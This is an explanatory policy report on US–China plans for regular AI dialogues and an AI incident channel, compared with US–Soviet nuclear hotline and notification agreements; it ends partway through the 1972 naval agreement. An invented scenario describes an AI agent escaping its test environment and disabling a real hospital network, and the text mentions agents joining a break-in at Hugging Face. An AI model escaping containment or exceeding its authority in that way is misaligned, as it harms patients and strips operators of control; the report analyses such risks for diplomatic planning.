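# Regular updates and urgent notifications between governments about advanced AI

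## What are scheduled updates and urgent notices between governments, and what are they for?

A scheduled update is a meeting or transfer of information between governments at agreed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. An urgent notice is a message that one government sends another outside that schedule because an event they defined in advance has occurred or is likely. Rival states have used both since the Cold War to keep surprises from escalating into conflict. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to have both for artificial intelligence: another AI dialogue by the end of November and a communication channel for AI incidents, Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported, citing China's Commerce Ministry. It was unclear from American plans set out on 10 November whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks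 to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

A trigger is the description of an event that obliges or invites a government to send an urgent notice. The government sends the notice through an incident channel, which consists of the contacts, equipment and procedures that the two sides maintain for this purpose. The notice goes to a point of contact, the named office or person that must receive and answer it. Some governments run a risk reduction centre, a permanently staffed office that sends and receives notices under their agreements. The United States has one for nuclear matters in the State Department.

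After a scheduled meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own account of what happened, which may differ from the other side's. Track II dialogues run alongside the official meetings and bring together experts who do not officially represent their governments. These experts can also help prepare the official talks. Reuters reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a US–China Track II dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official dialogue.

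### Hotlines, limits and verification

A commitment to send urgent notices is narrower than a hotline, though press reports tend to call any such arrangement a hotline, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did. Strictly, a hotline is a direct line between leaders or senior officials for conversation in a crisis. The link between Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963 as a pair of teletype terminals, and *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) explains that its designers meant it for the two leaders in emergencies and never for routine use. The leaders can send any message over it, including threats. A commitment to send urgent notices settles in advance when a government should send one and what it should cover. Two duty officers could exchange most of these messages without involving a head of government.

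A government could keep its commitments to send scheduled updates and urgent notices and still train whatever AI it liked, because neither commitment limits what it builds. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi did affirm a limit, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts this as the only concrete AI understanding the two countries had reached. It restricts how a government uses AI but doesn't require it to notify anyone. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI. These might be limits, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them.

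Verification lets a government check for itself. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory. With a notice, the recipient gets only what the sender chose to write. Notices are therefore easier to agree on, since states are reluctant to make deals that expose too much of what they can do, but they are also weaker as proof.

Diplomats class both scheduled exchanges and urgent notices as confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as sharing information, that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces or technology. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop on applying such measures to AI, held by the AI company OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab. The participants listed hotlines and incident sharing separately.

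### Two information problems

An urgent notice is meant to keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The American working paper of December 1962 that led to the Moscow hotline described how easily a government can take an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one. In a crisis, the paper warned, "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". The Americans wrote it with the recent Cuban missile crisis in mind. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had sometimes taken many hours, and at one point, Miller recounts, Kennedy's advisers had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and could only speculate about what Moscow intended.

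Governments also benefit from having a channel for asking each other questions. In 1950, the United States received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. It did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously, and War on the Rocks calls the results calamitous.

Scheduled updates give officials the background they need to interpret urgent notices. An official who receives an odd message has to judge how odd it is, so she needs to know what the other side's companies normally test, what has gone wrong there before, and what its officials mean by the terms they use. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the American and Chinese readouts of the Beijing summit of May 2026 and found that both governments claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. If that can happen in a text that diplomats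 prepared for publication, terms like "contained" or "unauthorised" will be no clearer in a message drafted in a hurry. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren accordingly put shared definitions first among the tasks of the standing body they propose.

Regular meetings also help participants get to know each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they need the emergency channel. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose also sending routine messages through the incident channel to keep it working. These measures don't guarantee that either government will respond in a crisis. Beijing has negotiated several crisis links with Washington but, according to War on the Rocks, rarely uses them when a crisis comes.

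### What is different about AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* gives Anthropic's Mythos as the American example and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the Chinese one. Their generality matters for diplomacy because a model that writes ordinary software may also be good at breaking into it, and there is no separate military version for governments to count.

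An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. While a chatbot gives text to a person, who decides what to do with it, an agent logs in, runs a program, reads the result and tries again. Its operators can run hundreds of copies at once. In July 2026, about 700 agents built on OpenAI models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

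Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop it. If an agent exceeds its authority but an engineer switches it off a minute later, that is a malfunction rather than loss of control, though perhaps a revealing one. The phrase "loss of control" is in use in both Washington and Beijing. Reuters reported that China's cyberspace regulator has warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the Trump administration has officially called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since September 2026, when the White House said the two presidents had agreed on the name. The name does not indicate how capable a system is.

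Most of the experience with urgent notices comes from nuclear weapons. Governments own their missiles and know when they have fired one, but private companies build most frontier AI models, so the ministry that is supposed to warn a foreign government may be among the last to hear about an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that make their large AI companies report serious incidents.

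Satellites, and then radar, can detect a missile launch, but a foreign government cannot see an AI system misbehaving inside a data centre until the effects reach its own networks. Even then, it may not be clear whether a person or a machine made the decision. In 2021, for example, a United Nations report described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon in use, and specialists argued at length about the claim. Shoker and colleagues cite the case to show how hard it is for outsiders to work out what a team of people and machines has done.

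AI changes faster than missiles do, so a list of alarming capabilities can go out of date between one annual meeting and the next. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain missile launches, both knew what a launch was, and the word still means the same thing. With AI models, even the developer often learns what a system can do only by testing it after training, and rivals follow quickly. Reuters noted that Chinese firms had within recent months unveiled what they described as Mythos-like products.

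### A hospital network goes down

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that a US–China channel might handle, for example, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The following version of this example uses invented details and two countries, A and B.

Suppose the patient records of a hospital network in country B become unreadable at two in the morning, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals. By six, B's cybersecurity agency has traced the intrusion to servers rented by an AI company in country A. The company had been testing an agent on a simulated hospital, but the agent escaped the test environment and continued its task on a real one. B doesn't know about the test or the escape. Its logs are consistent with an attack ordered by A's government, an attack by criminals who got hold of the company's model, or an agent acting unprompted. B's cabinet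 meets at noon and can wait, cut its networks off from A's, or retaliate.

With no channel, B summons A's ambassador, who has heard nothing. He would deny everything in all three stories, so B learns very little from his denial, and its ministers fall back on what they already think of A. If they retaliate against one of A's power companies, A's government may not yet know about the hospital, because the engineers responsible for the agent are still arguing over what it did. A then sees an unprovoked attack on its grid, and each country believes the other started the conflict.

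Suppose instead that the two governments meet once a year, and that the last meeting was seven months ago and the next is five months away. At the last one, B's officials learned that A's companies test agents on simulated break-ins and that agents have escaped before. This helps B's cabinet take the possibility of an accident seriously, but the cabinet still doesn't know what happened last night. Someone in B calls an official at A's testing institute whose business card they have. She has no authority to answer, no duty to ask the company, and a reasonable fear of saying something wrong.

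An emergency line without regular meetings gives B facts but no context. Suppose that at nine an office in A sends a message reporting that an AI agent belonging to a named company left its test environment at 23:40, that the company shut it down at 04:10, and that no government body was involved. The message lists the addresses and stolen passwords the agent used. B's technicians can use the addresses at once to look for further damage. But nobody in B has received such a message before or knows the people who sent it, so B can't tell whether A always discloses such incidents or only does so when it wants to hide something. The two governments have also never agreed on whether "shut down" covers copies of the agent running elsewhere. Some ministers will believe the message is a prepared excuse.

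If A and B have both scheduled updates and urgent notices, the same message arrives on a form that their officials drafted together, from an office that B's duty officer has practised with. B knows that such tests take place. It asks whether other copies are running, gets an answer within the hour, and finds that the times match its own logs. A hostile government could still have written all of it, and the cabinet cannot rule that out by noon. But it has a decent reason to hold off for a day, and a technical job it can do with A's help in the meantime. The whole case depends on the assumption that the company told A's government before nine o'clock.

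### What a design has to settle

Governments hold scheduled exchanges on dates set in advance. Rules for urgent notices take more drafting, because the parties must agree on what triggers a notice, how quickly it must be sent, what it contains, who receives it, whether sending it is mandatory, and what happens afterwards.

Elmgren and Koh propose that the trigger be an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a model's gradual decline. The hospital case would probably qualify, but an agent that escaped and did no harm would not, even though B might very much want to know about it.

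A deadline has to specify when the clock starts. It could start when the event happens, when the company notices it, or when the government has confirmed the facts, and these may be days apart. Existing arrangements are not a useful guide to how fast notices should be. For example, the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too long for B's cabinet to wait. The first message sent under a short deadline will be incomplete and partly wrong, so the arrangement has to allow for corrections.

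Elmgren and Koh propose limiting the channel to technical facts, excluding any discussion of blame, and handling clearly hostile acts by states through other mechanisms. This is reasonable, since arguments over blame could wreck the channel. But B's cabinet wants to know at noon who was to blame, and B cannot tell at the outset whether the incident was a hostile act by a state. Times, addresses and the company's name indicate who was to blame only indirectly. The notice may also have to state plainly that no government body gave the order, though that assurance may be of limited value.

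The recipient could be a foreign ministry, a technical agency, a military command or a leader's office. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because, they argue, political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. They would pair diplomats with technical staff who can interpret the messages. But Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should be told quickly.

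Making the duty to notify binding makes notices more likely but discourages some governments from signing. Shoker and colleagues observe that voluntary measures attract governments that would not stake their credibility on a treaty, but that governments can also abandon such measures more easily. Elmgren and Koh choose the voluntary form and even avoid the word "reporting", which they think sounds like regulation. One drawback of the voluntary form is that a government can infer nothing from another's silence. Under a binding duty, it could infer that the other government either does not know of a problem or is hiding something.

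A and B also need to agree on what happens after an urgent notice is sent. A needs an acknowledgement to know that somebody read the message. B needs to know whether it may ask questions, whether A has to answer them, and whether it can expect practical help, such as a list of the passwords the agent stole. Godek and Elmgren would add a joint review after the emergency, which would also give the next scheduled meeting something concrete to discuss. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about what follows an alert on the American and Chinese channel, or about who would be on duty to read one.

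## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue and an incident channel, which are based on two separate but nearly matching texts. American officials also describe an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but no published text contains it. By early December, it was still unclear whether the session the two governments had promised for November had taken place.

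### Geneva, Lima and a long gap

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with two Americans: Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, given in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), each side explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. The Chinese delegation, which included the cyberspace regulator and the science and industry ministries, wanted the United Nations to be the main venue for governing AI and protested against American restrictions on Chinese technology. The ministry reported no joint text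 and no date for a second round.

Biden and Xi themselves affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the White House included the affirmation in its published readout. It didn't set up meetings or points of contact for officials, and it doesn't require either government to show the other how it keeps humans in control. Trump took office two months later, and official AI talks didn't resume until September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva talks.

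### From Beijing to New York

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China confirmed afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing it. Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). They can easily share this concern because neither has to admit that its own companies' systems might be the problem.

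The summit's publicity was mostly about topics other than AI. In the headline of its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promised "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry, which fits Liu's observation that Washington publicized deals after the summit while Beijing publicized a doctrine. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. This modest claim is probably fair, since the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI but had not agreed on anything more about it.

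Arranging the first session took four months. In July, Reuters' sources expected it before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, discussed AI in New York on 20 September, at the start of four days of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the discussion the next day. The consultations also covered tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier arrangement from Kuala Lumpur, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

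China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue, although the foreign ministry had already used the word "first" for the talks in Geneva. The New York talks were higher-level. China had sent a department head to Geneva to meet a US special envoy and a White House technology official, whereas in New York a Chinese vice premier met the US treasury secretary. Those two are senior enough to commit their governments, but they also had to discuss tariffs, and it is an open question whether trade officials are the right hosts for talks on AI.

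Bessent said on CNBC on Monday that the two sides would set up an "incident line" and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss protocols for it. He wanted them to agree first on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no state. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* also reports that he held OpenAI's management, rather than "a bunch of agents", responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. He may be right about liability, but holding a company liable afterwards does not get the news to its government in time to warn anyone.

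### The two texts of September

On 24 September, Xi said at the White House welcoming ceremony that both countries, as AI powers, had the ability and the responsibility to develop and manage the technology well. The White House published a fact sheet on the visit late the next evening, and the Chinese foreign ministry followed on 26 September with eight points of consensus. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American passages on AI. The Chinese passages appear in English in an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and in Chinese in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *計畫11月再見面 美中AI對話將討論什麼*.

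| | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
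| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two governments disagree about whether they agreed on the name. Asked about "super intelligence" on the evening of 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The spokesperson added that all parties could keep discussing the technology as it developed and look for consensus. This was a polite way of not accepting the term, because it treated consensus as something still to be reached.

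The difference matters little for now, but it could cause trouble once somebody drafts a trigger for notifications. "Superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human, so a lawyer who read "SI incident" in that sense could conclude that no incident so far had qualified. Using the same term in both language versions, and defining it there, would remove the problem.

The dates don't match either. The White House's wording, "by November", allows a session in October, but the Chinese foreign ministry's does not. The foreign ministry's wording allows a session in late November, which fits the White House's only if "by November" includes November itself. The commerce ministry's phrase, "before the end of November", allows both dates. This difference is unlikely to cause a dispute over a single meeting, but the two governments would need to be more exact about a notice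 due within hours.

### What neither government has specified

In September, the US and Chinese governments promised to set up a means of communication, but neither promised to send anything through it. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power utility, for example, the US government could stay silent without violating either text.

The published passages also do not list the events that should trigger a notice, set a deadline for sending one, or name an office in either government to send or receive it. They do not require AI companies to tell their own governments about an incident. Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, raised two of these gaps with AFP, asking whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the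 Atomic Scientists*, found it unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country. The September texts do not resolve this problem, which also arises in the hospital example.

The Chinese side seems aware that much remains to be agreed. On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster CCTV, published an article citing people involved in the Chinese negotiations. They said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. According to the article, officials could first agree on grades of risk and on which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, which they would need to do before settling which events to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if a side fails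 to report. Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* attributes this agenda to the negotiators. UDN's version quotes them only on the shortage of time and the plan for November, and the agenda reads more like the account's own view. The agenda is therefore a good indication of what Beijing is thinking about, but it may not be a negotiating position.

Still, the list overlaps with Bessent's. Both begin with agreement on what the serious dangers are, and both include AI systems that escape control. But Bessent put hackers near the top, while the Chinese article proposes a consequence when a government doesn't report, which would make reporting closer to an obligation than a courtesy. The article also calls for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, which could be hard to reconcile with a channel that two rivals will use mainly for information they'd rather not publish. The American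 side had released no details beyond the fact sheet when UDN's *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026) compared the two positions in early October.

Trump's support for the project has been uneven. Zaobao reported that on 29 September, days after the summit, he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more room to approve these talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump could oppose joint governance and still approve a channel for warnings, since it would hinder American companies very little as long as it doesn't come with rules about what they can build.

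### Shenzhen

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next meeting. He said Trump and Xi would advance the new dialogue in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

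*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries the speech, describes the channel as a way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. The September texts had promised communication about "incidents". A government sends an alert unprompted, so this description is closer to a commitment to give urgent notice. But limiting alerts to "serious" incidents would exclude many events, and nobody has said who decides what is serious. The wording may be the reporter's paraphrase, so any conclusions drawn from it should be tentative.

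Trump and Xi met on 19 November. They also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three leaders issued a declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. Its four points cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and it does not mention AI. In the fourth point, the leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable for the dialogue, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted. They also did not repeat the sentence from Lima about human control of nuclear weapons, although the fourth point would have been the natural place for it.

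A day later, Bessent gave several versions on CNBC of what the two presidents had agreed on AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes three: that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

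These versions would have different effects. An air defence battery that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person can react would need a human for each decision under the first version. It might be exempt under the second, if shooting down a missile isn't a major action. The third version applies to the launch of an operation, so a commander could approve an attack and then leave machines to choose targets for hours. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who weighs the evidence or one who presses a button when prompted.

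Xi's side of the conversation is known only from a summary by Xinhua, China's state news agency. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it, because Xi was proposing joint work and the quoted words refer to AI in general without mentioning armed forces.

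No written statement released after the talks contains the Shenzhen understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding would reach much further than the Lima sentence if its terms were clear, but only the Lima sentence is in writing. A spoken understanding may be of some use to two presidents who meet often, but a Chinese colonel or an American procurement officer can't apply it because they can't look up what it requires.

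It also has no provision for notice. If one country's system began an attack that no human had ordered, nothing in Bessent's account would require that country to tell the other, although few messages could be more urgent. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Officials would need such scenarios to define a "major" operation and to decide when to send a warning.

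### Did the November session take place?

A short Taiwanese newspaper report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives the only precise date for the next session, the 27th. It says that the two sides had recently confirmed the date and that their teams had been working on the agenda and the list of participants in person and online. The report doesn't name the month, but it refers to Bessent's remarks "on the 10th", which suggests November. It also says that in September the two sides had agreed only to meet again in the fourth quarter, which is less specific than any of the official wordings.

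No public report that the meeting took place had appeared by early December, and neither government is known to have published a readout. It is therefore unclear whether the meeting happened, and no results are known. The date comes from a single newspaper, which did not say which official had confirmed it. It was also the day after Thanksgiving, an odd but possible choice for an American delegation.

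The lack of an announcement is some evidence against a formal session, because China's commerce ministry publicised less important meetings that same week. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reported that the ministry released an account of two days of farm trade talks in Beijing on 25 November. The ministry would presumably also have announced an AI dialogue led by a vice premier, though it might not have announced a lower-level or preparatory meeting.

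Another explanation is that both governments consider the promise kept. Bessent said in September that the officials would meet next in Shenzhen, and in November he presented the leaders' meeting there as the occasion to advance the dialogue. If officials discussed AI on the sidelines of that summit, Washington could count this as the November exchange, but nobody has published an account of such a discussion either.

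The dispute over chips may also have delayed the session, though there is no direct evidence that it did. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. China's commerce ministry, which also speaks for the trade consultations that include the AI dialogue, replied that the curbs broke the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. Yet on 24 November the ministry extended a pause on its own curbs on exports of minerals such as gallium, a conciliatory step according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

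Other contacts went ahead. A working group on military crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and in early December Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). That meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Florida, would give them another chance to announce a date or a result. So far, the only AI session both governments have confirmed since 2024 is the one in New York.

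### Other arrangements for comparison

On 1 April 2024, Britain's technology secretary and the US commerce secretary signed a memorandum under which the two countries' new AI safety institutes would develop tests for advanced models together, share information about what models can do, and exchange staff. They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, then OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

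The British and American ministers named two technical offices at the start and gave them a first task. This is roughly the exchange of testing practice that Bessent said he expected with China. It would be much harder to arrange between rivals, because sharing a good test of whether a model can break into networks would also reveal which weaknesses the testers know about. Britain and the United States already shared intelligence and had companies willing to give both institutes early access. Their announcement covered testing but did not create a procedure for urgent notices, so it offers a precedent for scheduled updates between the United States and China but little for an incident channel.

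China has also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that these partnerships frightened Washington into asking for the September talks. The timing gives this claim little support, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue. The partnerships may help Beijing spread its technology and its ideas about governance, but few frontier models come from the Global South, so they can't replace a channel to the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic build their models.

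## How did Washington and Moscow build routine exchanges and urgent notices?

The American and Soviet governments set up a link between their leaders in 1963, but neither promised to send anything over it. The American and Chinese texts of September 2026 had the same gap. Over 25 years, Washington and Moscow filled it by agreeing first on events that would require a government to send a notice, then on regular meetings, and finally on permanently staffed offices and standard messages. Under New START, the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged about six notices a day, nearly all routine.

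### A link between leaders

In the memorandum signed in Geneva on 20 June 1963, the two governments made one political commitment, which was that each would keep the link working on its own territory and promptly deliver to its head of government any message from the other's. The rest of the text, available in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), mostly covers equipment. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. If it failed, operators had to switch quickly to a radio circuit, which ran through Tangier according to Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace archive.

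Each side wrote messages in its own language, and the recipient translated them. The Soviet Union therefore gave the United States four sets of Russian teleprinter equipment, with a year's supply of spare parts, and received four English sets in return. Each government also made the code tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them through the other's embassy. The memorandum required both governments to designate agencies to run the link. These agencies could settle technical matters with each other directly, without going through diplomats.

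The text's only guidance on when to use the link is the phrase "in time of emergency". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*, the Americans had earlier suggested reserving the link for a military crisis that might directly threaten either country and was moving too fast for ordinary consultation, though they added that other uses would not make it less effective.

The hotline had its first real test on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. At 7:57 that morning the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, telephoned President Johnson to say that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wanted to speak to him on it, according to the Johnson presidential library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* says Kosygin's message arrived at 7:59 and calls it the first substantive message in the link's history.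 Johnson approved a reply at 8:47. American operators sent it at 8:57 and their Soviet counterparts had it two minutes later, according to the archival note to *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967). Translating, discussing and drafting had taken most of an hour.

Over the six days of the war the two leaders exchanged 20 messages, one of which closely resembled an urgent notice. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier. Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean could have taken the flight for an American entry into the war. Johnson saw this risk himself and, although no agreement obliged him to, used the link to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. He also asked Kosygin to inform the right people.

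Kosygin also used the link on 10 June to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel stopped fighting. According to the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Soviet operators sent the message at 8:48, the Americans received it at 8:52, a translator read it off at 9:00, and the president had it at 9:05.

Both leaders praised the link afterwards. But Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* points out that no scholar had examined what it contributed to this or any other crisis, so nobody could say whether it deserved the praise. The paper also notes that Moscow started most of the exchanges. The 1967 record is good evidence that two leaders will use a fast link once a war has begun, but it shows much less about whether a government will volunteer news of its own mistake.

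### Notice of unexplained events

On 30 September 1971, the Soviet and American governments first committed to sending each other urgent notices, in what is usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. It grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where the delegations set up one special working group to draft rules for exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another to improve the hotline, which gained satellite circuits. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the agreement's nine short articles in full. The agreement is the closest model for notices about AI because much of it concerns events that nobody can yet explain.

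Under Article 1, each government agrees to maintain its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to improve them "as it deems necessary". Each government therefore sets its own standard.

Under Article 2, the governments must notify each other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the article covers "unexplained" incidents, a government must report one even before it knows the cause. If it had to report only accidents, it could wait until its investigators were sure that one had happened, which might take weeks. In the hospital example, an equivalent rule would require country A to send a message as soon as it learned that an agent had left its test environment, even if its engineers still disagreed about why.

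The same article requires the government whose weapon is involved to do everything it can to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. The government receiving the notice can therefore expect the sender to be acting on the problem as well as reporting it.

Article 3 requires each government to tell the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it finds signs of interference with those systems or their communications, provided that the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. The duty falls on the government that detects the problem, so in the hospital example, country B would have to write first. This is a sensible rule for AI too, because the victim of an intrusion will often know about it before the government of the country it came from. But reporting what sensors have detected also reveals something about the sensors,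 and a cybersecurity agency would have the same worry about its logs.

Article 4 requires each government to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country. It sets no minimum notice period, so a warning an hour before launch would satisfy it. It does not cover launches in other directions or tests that stay within the launching country.

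Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each government must act in a way that makes the other less likely to misread it, and it "may inform the other Party or request information" if it thinks this would help avert war. The article gives both governments an agreed occasion to ask questions, though it does not require either to answer. Washington lacked such an occasion in 1950, when it received China's indirect warnings over Korea.

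Article 6 finally established some agreed uses for the hotline. Governments must send urgent notices and questions mainly over it, and they can send everything else through any channel, including diplomats. Under Article 7 they consult on how the agreement is working "as mutually agreed", with no set dates. Article 8 gives the agreement unlimited duration, so no later government has had to negotiate an extension. Article 9 brought it into force on the day of signature.

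Articles 2 and 3 share a threshold, the risk of nuclear war, and each government judges for itself whether an event reaches it. A government that wanted to stay silent could always decide that the risk was too small. But because the threshold depends on an event's possible consequences rather than on particular equipment, half a century of new missiles and warning systems has not made it obsolete. For a technology that changes as fast as AI, this kind of threshold has a considerable advantage over a list of capabilities.

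The agreement leaves out most of the practical details. It doesn't set a form for notices or name an office to send them, and it requires notice "immediately" without specifying the moment from which that is measured.

### Meetings with dates

In May 1972 the two countries added regular meetings, beginning with their navies. Soviet and American warships had been shadowing each other closely for years, and their aircraft flew low over each other's decks. The agreement they signed on 25 May, usually known as the Incidents at Sea Agreement, required ships to keep well clear of each other, barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, and required commanders to use agreed signals to show what they intended.

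Under Article VI of the agreement, each side warns the other of dangerous activities on the high seas, normally at least three to five days ahead, through the radio broadcasts that all mariners use. If a collision or another incident occurs, the two navies exchange information through the naval attachés in their embassies, a channel that is slow and deliberately low-level.

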